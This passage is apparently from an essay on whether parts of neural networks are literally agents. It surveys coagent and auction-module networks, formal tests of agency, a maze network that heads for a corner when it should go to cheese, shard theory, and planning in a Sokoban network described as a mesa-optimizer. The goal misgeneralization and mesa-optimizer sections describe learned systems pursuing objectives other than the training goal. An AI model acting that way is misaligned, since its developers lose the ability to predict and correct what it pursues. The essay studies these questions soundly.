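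This work sets a stricter standard for calling a component unnecessary on an input. Removing *any* combination of the unnecessary components, not just all of them together, must leave the result unchanged. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so neither counts as unnecessary. The rule therefore exposes the kind of cancelling pair that Makelov and colleagues could not exclude. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls components that meet all its requirements strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms.

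If a decomposition produced a component that a model needed for the Space Needle's location and for nothing else, "this component stores the fact" would be close to literally true. But the rule about combinations doesn't guarantee a single answer. With max(a, b) and both parts at 1, we can call a unnecessary and keep b, or the reverse. Both choices satisfy the rule, and nothing in the network favors one over the other.

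## Networks whose units were designed as agents

A few researchers have built networks in which each part receives a reward and follows its own rule for getting more of it. Unlike GPT-2's attention heads, these parts were designed to pursue goals. If agent-like descriptions are literally true of any single component, they should be true of these parts, much as "implements" is literally true of a compiled transformer.

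### Hedonistic neurons

The idea began as a theory of the brain. Harry Klopf proposed in a 1972 report, and later in his book *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), that single nerve cells seek excitation and avoid inhibition. In his theory, after a cell fires, its connections change so that it fires more readily in the same situation if excitation followed, and less readily if inhibition followed. According to *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2019), Klopf thought this could explain standard models of how animals learn by association and reward.

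The computer scientist Andrew Barto turned a similar idea into a training method for artificial networks in 1985. He described his units as self-interested. Each unit's output is partly random, and all the units then receive the same signal of success or failure. Each unit's weights change to make its last output more probable for that input after a success and less probable after a failure. Without the randomness, a unit would never produce the alternative output, so training could not compare the two.

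This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a number called the reward, and changes to receive a higher reward. The system's rule for choosing outputs is called its policy.

### Coagent networks

Thomas (2011), in *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks*, developed the approach for tasks that take many steps, where the reward may come long after the outputs that led to it. He built networks out of "coagents" (short for conjugate agents), each of which runs its own reinforcement-learning rule. In his version, a coagent's update uses only its input, its output and an error signal that a separate component, the critic, broadcasts to all coagents.

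Kostas and colleagues give a simpler version without a critic. At the end of each attempt at the task, every coagent i updates its parameters θᵢ as follows:

```
θᵢ ← θᵢ + α × Σₜ γᵗ × Gₜ × ∂ ln πᵢ(Xₜ, Uₜ, θᵢ) / ∂θᵢ
```

Here Xₜ is the coagent's input at step t, Uₜ is its output, and πᵢ is the probability of that output given that input. The derivative is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more probable. Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards, α sets the size of the update, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Outputs followed by a large reward therefore become more probable. The formula does not include the other coagents' parameters.

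Together, these separate updates still improve the whole network. The probability of everything the coagents output during an attempt is a product, with one factor for each output. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only coagent i's terms contain θᵢ. Coagent i's local derivative with respect to θᵢ is therefore the same as the whole network's. Since every coagent receives the network's reward, the average local update points in the direction that raises the network's expected reward fastest as θᵢ changes.

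For example, suppose two coagents each output 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if both output 1 and 0 otherwise. The first outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.4. Raising the first probability to 0.6 would raise the expected reward to 0.48, which is a slope of 0.8. Suppose the first coagent's local rule has its probability p as the only parameter. The coagents receive a reward only when both output 1, which happens 40% of the time. In those cases, the first coagent's update is the derivative of ln p, which is 1/p, or 2 (before multiplying by α). Its average update is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which equals the slope even though the first coagent never receives the second one's probability as an input.

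A single update is much less reliable than the average update, because a coagent gets the same credit for a reward whether or not its output helped. Kostas and colleagues prove that under standard conditions, including steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the network still settles where no small change improves its expected reward. Their proof treats everything outside a coagent, including the other coagents, as its environment. A 2011 proof covered only two coagents and did not show that the environment in its analysis was the one a coagent actually faces. Kostas and colleagues also extend their result to networks with loops and to coagents that run at different times.

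A coagent can be a single unit or an entire deep network. *Coagent Networks Revisited* (2020) describes the whole network as one random policy that can be broken down into smaller ones. The environment responds only to the final action, so the network is one agent from the outside, and its division into many concerns how it learns.

### Modules that bid for control

Coagents share one reward, but in the networks described in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), each module has a separate objective, and the modules compete in auctions for the right to act. Each module can do only one thing, such as moving right or rotating an image, and learns how much to bid in each situation. The highest bidder acts, which changes the situation, and a new auction begins.

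The auctions follow the rules of the economist William Vickrey: the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose four modules would earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 by acting. If they all bid those values, the last one wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. The table shows what happens when one module changes its bid and the others remain truthful:

| Value of winning | Bid | Result | Price | Gain |
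|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (truthful) | Wins | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | Wins | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (truthful) | Loses | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Wins | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A module's bid determines whether it wins, but the price it pays depends only on the other modules' bids. If the highest rival bid is m and winning is worth v, the module gains v − m by winning, so winning is worthwhile exactly when v is greater than m. A bid of v wins in exactly those cases. If winners paid their own bids instead, the module with a value of 0.8 would gain nothing by bidding 0.8 and 0.19 by winning with a bid of 0.61, and its best bid would depend on a guess about the rivals' bids.

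In tasks with several steps, an action may be valuable only because of what it makes possible later. The winner of one round therefore also receives the winning bid of the next:

```
gain = reward + γ × (highest bid next round) − (second-highest bid this round)
```

If the modules in the table bid truthfully in the next round, this round's winner receives 0.8 (with γ at 1), but the next winner pays only 0.6, so no module pays the remaining 0.2. A module could also bid far above its value without paying more, which would inflate the previous winner's income. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they include at least two copies of every module. The two highest truthful bids are then both 0.8, so the next winner pays what the previous one receives.

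The guarantee is weaker over several rounds, because the value of winning one round depends on bids in later rounds. Truthful bidding is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no module can gain by changing its bid alone, but there can also be equilibria in which the wrong module wins. For example, if winning is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, and they bid 100 and 0, the first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2. The copies also make such equilibria less likely by adding competition.

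In a test with the four values in the table, the modules with copies learned bids closest to the true values. In another test, modules had to move along a chain of states to a reward at the far end, and the groups without copies failed to find the best policy. Chang and colleagues also trained modules to reach one of two goals and then switched the reward to the other goal. The modules adapted faster than a single policy choosing among the same skills, and fewer of their weights changed. This suggests that the modules are more separable than the parts of an ordinary network. However, each module's bids come from a small neural network whose units were not designed as agents.

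### Three tests for agency

A part designed as an agent may not be one, just as a loop named "UNDERSTAND" may not understand anything. Researchers have proposed formal tests for agency that don't require knowing the design.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities are reversed, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. To ensure that the mouse adapts because of what its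 choice brings about, Kenton and colleagues also check that the policy stops responding to such changes when the choice has no effect.

A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler.

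Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, test how well different kinds of model predict behaviour, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. One kind treats the system as a device that maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent that usually picks the best action for some goal. With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent models)
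    / [P(behaviour | agent models) + P(behaviour | device models)]
```

The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds favoured the agent models by about 940 to 1. The odds also favoured them when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the odds strongly favoured the device models. When it moved randomly, the calculated probability that it was a device was 92%, although neither kind of model predicted its movement well.

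The two tests give different results for fixed policies. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the game of Go, can play well by reacting to the current board without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing such a network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights stop changing, but that the training process is. They object that a test based only on actual behaviour can mistake the rock for an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues' test can identify an agent in one drawing of a causal model but not in another drawing of essentially the same model, and proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead.

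Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid such choices. They start from a common account of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior decision, which they call a reference frame. The boundary of a learning system could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be said to have that as its goal. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires a different output for the same input.

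Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof for later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is a matter of fact once we choose one. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing between them by how well they predict and explain.

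### Testing a single unit

A coagent that is still learning passes the test of Kenton and colleagues, provided that its learning rule counts as part of the coagent. If we change the task in the two-coagent example so that the reward comes when the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, the first coagent's updates now lower its probability of outputting 1. If we make the reward independent of the first coagent's output, its average update is zero.

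Kenton and colleagues' procedure might still not count a unit as a separate agent. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which the researchers regard as a mistake to fix. It would presumably merge coagents that share a reward in the same way. Auction modules should remain separate because their objectives differ. The procedure correctly identifies an "actor" and a "critic", whose objectives also differ, as two agents.

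A unit trained by backpropagation resembles the coagent on this test, because its behaviour also adapts to the effects of its output. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how each weight should change. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.5, the network's output is that activation times an outgoing weight of 1, and the right output is 1. Training raises the activation. If we instead fix the outgoing weight at −1, training lowers the activation, and if we fix it at 0, training leaves the activation unchanged.

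A coagent's learning rule uses only its own input and output and the reward. Backpropagation also uses the unit's outgoing weight and the error further on, so the system that adapts includes much of the network. Chang and colleagues draw a similar contrast, noting that weights trained by backpropagation share one optimisation problem rather than each having its own. For such a network, it is therefore more natural to call the whole training process the agent than to call each unit one.

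Once training ends and the weights are frozen, neither unit responds to a change in its output's effects unless its input carries information about the change and its weights already produce a suitable response. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that the way an agent transforms its input must be able to change over time, and a frozen unit doesn't meet this condition. Most of the components that interpretability researchers describe are frozen in this sense.

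The test of Orseau and colleagues gives less definite results for single units. For unit A in the toy network, "subtract the second number from the first and replace a negative result with zero" is short and always right, so a goal can't predict its output better. A frozen unit with thousands of weights has a long description, so a goal could in principle be the better model, but only if someone found one that predicted the unit's activations well. While a coagent is learning, "it produces whatever brings reward" predicts how its outputs will change. But device models can depend on the whole history of inputs and outputs, so the update formula is also a short device model. The result could go either way, as Orseau and colleagues say of the thermostat.

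| Unit | Adapts to the effects of its output? | Does a goal predict it better? | What a frame must include to make it an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coagent, still learning | Yes | Borderline | Its own learning rule |
| Unit in training by backpropagation | Yes, as part of the training process | Borderline at best | The training procedure and much of the network |
| Either unit with frozen weights | Generally no | No, if it has few weights | The past training, or a very broad idea of adapting |

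### Are "reward" and "bid" literal?

A sceptic could say that even a coagent is an agent only in a technical sense. Its reward is a number in a formula, and changing the plus sign in the update to a minus would turn the same number into a punishment. A module's bid is a random number drawn from a distribution that a neural network sets, and its payment is a subtraction. *Coagent Networks* (2023) puts quotation marks around "action space" when it uses the phrase for a coagent's possible outputs.

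The sceptic is right that these are technical terms, but technical terms can still be literally true of something. "Reward" here means the number whose average the updates increase, and a coagent's reward has that role. Economists also give "utility" and "bid" defined meanings when they write about people, and the argument for truthful bidding is the same whether the bidder is a person or a formula. Software already places bids in advertising auctions, so a bid doesn't require a mind. But those bids commit somebody to paying money, unlike any bid in a network.

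Some researchers classify thermostats as agents, while others say that thermostats only behave as if they were. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a middle position, proposing to study such "as-if" agency in simple systems even if the sceptics are right that something important is missing. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), expresses doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

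For a single unit, a more useful test is to replace "reward" with a neutral label such as R and see which parts of the description remain true. "This coagent's outputs change in ways that tend to raise R" would still be true, and an experimenter could test it. "Decides" is harder to defend, because each output is a random draw from probabilities that are fixed at the time, and the coagent adapts only over many attempts. "Self-interested" fits an auction module better than a coagent, because a coagent's reward is the reward for the whole network. "Hedonistic" suggests pleasure, which doesn't correspond to anything in the learning rule.

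## A maze-solving network: goals attributed to its parts

Training might produce parts with goals in an ordinary network, even though nobody designs those parts as agents. Some researchers think they found signs of this in a network trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers concluded that the network had several goals and that they could identify the components behind one of them.

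### The cheese and the corner

A network shows goal misgeneralization when it competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze task to study ways of preventing this, and credits Hubinger (2019) with the idea of a navigation task in which a location can stand in for the real goal. After Hubinger's work, Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15.

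*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mostly studies the fifth network. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and gives a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so the same picture always produces the same probabilities.

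Only reaching the cheese earned a reward. For this network, the cheese could be in any free square of a 5 × 5 region, so going to the corner was not enough, and training had to make the network respond to the cheese as well. The first two networks, for which going to the corner was almost always enough, did not pursue cheese outside that region at all.

In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at one square. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in such mazes, leaving out those with the cheese in its usual region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. They then tried to predict the outcome from three distances:

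| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese the shorter each distance was, and the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. An earlier blog post on the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), shows one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

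The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork is more surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues infer that being visually close to the cheese activates the pursuit of it. This effect is the least secure of the three. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13, but this one had it in only nine.

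Mini and colleagues take the predictions as evidence that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The figures show that the choice depends on the context, but a single rule could also produce this. The prediction itself comes from one formula that adds up three distances, and the network could similarly score every square for closeness to the corner and add a bonus for nearby cheese. The two proposed goals also don't explain all the behaviour, since the mouse reaches neither place in some mazes and often stops short of the corner. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, and later called that a mistake.

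A goal inferred from behaviour may also turn out to be something simpler. In a related maze task, agents that had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape seemed to prefer colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that which channel they used was arbitrary. The apparent preference for colour reflected how the agents detected the goal rather than what they wanted.

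### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the picture, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels whose pattern moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

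To check whether the rest of the network uses these channels, they patched all 11 with their values from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if all the walls are different. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

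A second test used every free square in 30 mazes, not only the forks, and measured the average change in the probabilities of the actions:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry something besides its location. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than expected. They suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour, and note that an average over all squares can hide a large change at a few important ones. The result at the forks supports the second point, because a change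 there can send the mouse to a different destination.

### Redirecting the mouse

If channel 55 passes the cheese's location to later layers, a false location in that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one of the channel's activations to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze matching that activation instead of to the real cheese. At other times the edit failed to draw the mouse there, much as real cheese sometimes fails to draw it.

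To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the shortest route to it. For a three-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is the cube root of their product, or about 0.76. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

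These scores are not success rates. A mouse with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could still arrive by a less direct path. Squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were the hardest to target. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that an edit in the largest mazes would bring the mouse to the top-left corner about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14%, but said that nobody had measured this.

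Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also responds to cheese in ways that don't depend on the 11 channels. So the channels are only one cause of where the mouse goes, though an unusually convenient one to control.

### A location or a motive?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why it wasn't just the network's belief about where the cheese is. The edits to channel 55 seem to fit belief better than motivation, since they change the destination but not the network's tendency to go there.

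One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains the cheese. By that definition, the channel is part of the motivation, but so is anything else that helps locate the cheese, and the word no longer distinguishes wanting something from knowing where it is. Another reply was that different channels seem to start computations that favour going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. That would be a better reason, but according to the post, its researchers did not yet deeply understand how later layers use any of the channels.

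In another experiment on the same question, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze, first with the cheese and then without it. They subtracted the second recording from the first to get what they call the cheese vector, then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork. Subtracting the vector differs from deleting the cheese from the picture, because the vector comes from the starting square and the activations change as the mouse moves.

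Mini and colleagues favour the simple explanation that subtracting the vector stops information about the cheese from reaching later layers. Two findings fit this better than the idea that subtracting the vector reduces a desire for cheese. First, adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, which makes sense if the network already detects the cheese. Second, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is. However, they also found a few mazes where subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects.

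They also made a vector for the corner. They altered the maze so that the mouse could reach a higher point at the top right, and took the difference between the activations for the altered and original mazes. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. In one example, they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector, and both effects appeared. This suggests the two influences are partly separable. The evidence would be more convincing if some edit had also weakened the pull of the corner without changing the pull of the cheese.

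### Shards that bid

Turner and others undertook the project because of shard theory, a proposal about how rewards shape what a system comes to value. A shard is a computation that influences decisions in certain contexts because it led to rewards in similar contexts before. In the standard example, a baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens whatever led the baby to drink, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a juice bottle when it sees one later. According to the theory, training produces many shards rather than one goal, and someone who knows the history of rewards can partly predict when each shard will be active.

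Shards are usually described as if they were agents that "care" about things, "bid" for plans, form "coalitions" and may even "seize power". In plainer terms, a shard is a subnetwork, only loosely connected to the others, that raises the scores of certain actions when the input resembles situations that led to reward. The network adds up the scores and converts them into probabilities.

Suppose that at a fork "right" leads to the cheese and "up" to the corner. Near the cheese, one subnetwork adds 2 to the score of "right" and another adds 1 to "up". Softmax, the standard way to convert scores into probabilities, then gives "right" a probability of 73%, if we ignore the other actions. Farther away, the cheese subnetwork adds only 0.5, and the probability falls to 38%. If another subnetwork also adds 1 to "right", the probability rises to 62%. The numbers 2 and 0.5 are the "bids", and the two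 subnetworks that raise the score of "right" are the "coalition". These subnetworks make no payments and have no separate objective, unlike the modules that Chang and colleagues trained to take part in auctions.

The plain version has testable alternatives. A network might first compute a destination and only then a direction, in which case the competition would be between targets, not actions. Or its parts might be so closely connected that nobody could divide it into subnetworks.

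Another researcher's analysis of the last convolutional layer in the same maze network gives some evidence on this. Many channels have a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go right". They indicate the way to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often indicate the way to the corner when it is elsewhere. The mouse's direction depends on which action gets the larger total, much as in shard theory. But because the same channels serve both destinations, two subnetworks can't stay separate all the way from the picture to the action, and any separation has to come before this layer.

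Before the project began, Turner predicted that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps, and the data from the main network supported this. He also argues that the results refute the idea that training simply selects whatever goal earns the most reward, because "go to the corner" would have earned less than "go to the cheese" even during training. This is a good argument against an extreme view, though a commenter doubted that anyone held it. The argument doesn't rule out a single conditional rule, such as "go towards the corner, and turn aside for cheese on the way", which would have earned nearly every reward in training.

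### Are shards subagents?

In most statements of shard theory, a shard carries out responses that earned rewards in the past and is not a small agent with plans of its own. Turner has said he didn't want readers to think he was positing homunculi, or little people inside the network. He guesses that even an advanced shard would not have its own model of the world, separate from the rest of the system. A reply from psychology is that people recall different memories in different moods, so each network of memories may be a small world model of its own.

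Another supporter of the theory is more willing to speak of agents. We usually think of a three-layer network trained on rewards as one agent, but this supporter argues that we could equally well call it three agents, one per layer, that pass messages to each other, because the training would be exactly the same. That is true, but we could also call any random selection of weights an agent without changing the training, so the argument gives us no reason to think that layers are agents.

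In a stronger form of the argument, the network receives rewards for several tasks, each layer handles only one task, and a reward changes only the layer that handled the rewarded task. Each layer would then have its own history of rewards, and its behaviour could reflect different values from the other layers'. The supporter admits that real training is much less tidy. The argument also fits the maze network badly, because that network was rewarded only for reaching cheese, and this one kind of reward produced both its tendency to go to the corner and its tendency to go to the cheese.

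Others have suggested conditions under which training might favour real subagents. Suppose an animal should fight or flee depending on how strong a predator is, but learns the predator's strength only at the last moment. It may do better to work out the best way to fight and the best way to flee in parallel, then choose between them. If both calculations require planning, the animal has two planners with different objectives. The proposed test is to give a network one crucial fact only at its last layer and look for two separate calculations in the earlier layers. The maze network does not meet this condition, because it receives the whole maze at every step.

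The disagreement has been hard to settle partly because the early accounts of shard theory did not define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a more formal starting point by treating agents as probabilistic models and examining how several of them can combine into a larger one. Its central hypothesis, which does not come from examining a network's internals, is that larger agents consist of subagents with their own preferences. If an agent is defined as a certain kind of probability distribution, "subagent" becomes a technical term, and part of a network could qualify as one without pursuing anything in the ordinary sense.

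### What the maze experiments support

There is good evidence that the 11 channels carry the location of the cheese and affect where the mouse goes. "Channel 55 tracks the cheese" is literally true if "tracks" means that its pattern of activations moves when the cheese does. Even that claim needs qualifying, because the channels also respond to something else about the maze.

It is less clear that the network has several separable goals. Follow-up work on maze networks in 2024 found that the distance to the cheese had its strongest influence in the later layers, which helps show where context matters but doesn't separate one goal from another. Separating them would take one edit that stops the mouse going to the cheese without affecting how it goes to the corner, and another that does the reverse, over many mazes. The first edit should also leave the network's information about the cheese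 intact. This could be checked by training a network both to move the mouse and to report where the cheese is. If an edit stopped the mouse from approaching the cheese wherever it was, while the reports stayed accurate, the edit would have removed something more like a motive than information about the cheese's location.

These experiments give no evidence that any part of the network has its own goal. Channel 55 fails the test of Kenton and colleagues, as components with frozen weights generally do, because it would keep marking the cheese even if an experimenter reversed its outgoing connections so that its activations drove the mouse away. To show that the channel had its own goal, the experimenter would have to resume training and find the channel adapting towards a result that the network's reward doesn't favour.

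## Networks reported to contain a planner or an optimiser

The maze network may only react to what it detects at each step. A network could instead work out several routes in advance, compare them and follow the best one. Researchers have reported roughly this kind of planning in networks that play harder games, and some call what they found an optimiser.

The usual definition of an optimiser comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call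 it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

If a network literally contains an optimiser of this kind, researchers should be able to find four parts:

1. **Candidates.** The network represents options, such as possible routes.
2. **Extension.** It has a way to generate new options or continue unfinished ones.
3. **Evaluation.** It scores the options against an objective.
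4. **Choice.** The scores determine which option it uses.

A car's navigation system has all four. It builds routes road by road, adds up the minutes each route would take, and displays the quickest.

### Reading and changing plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent network, the DRC, that plays Sokoban well. The version in these studies has three layers and runs them three times before every move (each run is a "tick"), and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, laid out like the board. Training rewards the network for solving levels but gives it no model of how the game works. Researchers call the whole network an "agent", which in reinforcement learning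 is a technical term for whatever selects the actions.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations for one square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

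They then tried to change the plans in two sets of 200 levels. In the first set, the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, a box could reach a target by either kind of route. They had also trained probes for the player's own movements. In each set, they added the matching probe's vectors to the activations to mark the short route "never" and the first step of the long route as planned. When they changed the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases in the first set, and the box took it in 80.6% of cases in the second. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

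Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels and another network of the same design. Their box probe predicted over 90% of pushes even 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations changed the direction of a push as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions, provided the push didn't obviously ruin the level. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better one. The activations are therefore more like a plan that the network keeps revising than a fixed sequence of moves.

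### Extra time to compute

Both groups gave the network extra time by making it stand still at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues found that over 15 extra ticks, the plan became a better prediction of what the network eventually did. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7% and helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the network solved only with the idle steps, it often pushed the first box too early when it didn't have them.

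The network also sometimes delays without being forced to, walking in a circle before it touches a box even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this "pacing" gives the network time to improve its plan. About 75% of the early circles disappeared when the network had already stood still for six steps. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

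This is good evidence that the delays help and that training favoured them. The researchers also call most of the circles "deliberate", which is a stronger claim. Training can optimise a network to delay, much as a designer optimises a bottle cap, without the network representing extra time as a goal.

### How the network builds a plan

A second paper from the same group explains where the plans come from. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that no probe is needed to read most of the plan, because single channels already represent it. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box at that square will go right. They call these path channels, and by examining the weights between them they pieced together the following process:

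1. **Start.** Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels next to them.
2. **Extend.** Other weights continue each path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Turning has smaller weights than going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activations, which keep a path from running through them.
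4. **Prune.** The weights that extend paths also spread these negative activations back along a blocked path, which erases it and lets another form.
5. **Choose.** Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one soon eliminates the weaker.

Interventions support several of these steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier ticks, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 levels. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the connections through which the paths compete left both active.

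"The network extends a path from the box" is therefore close to literally true, since the researchers can identify the path, the weights that extend it and the effect of changing them. The account is partial because they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels and demonstrated some steps only in single levels.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, though with low confidence, that the network searches. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They looked for activations that represent a plan's value and found none. The benefit of extra time also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", and that the answer is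 yes.

The new evidence was the competition between paths. The activations in the path channels behave somewhat like scores, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the path with the higher activations wins. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations don't capture a path's length, whereas the training reward does, since it falls by 0.1 with each step. The shorter path usually wins because it is finished first. Suppose one route has 4 squares and another has 10, and each tick adds a square at both ends. The first route is complete after two ticks and may eliminate the second, which needs five, before it is finished.

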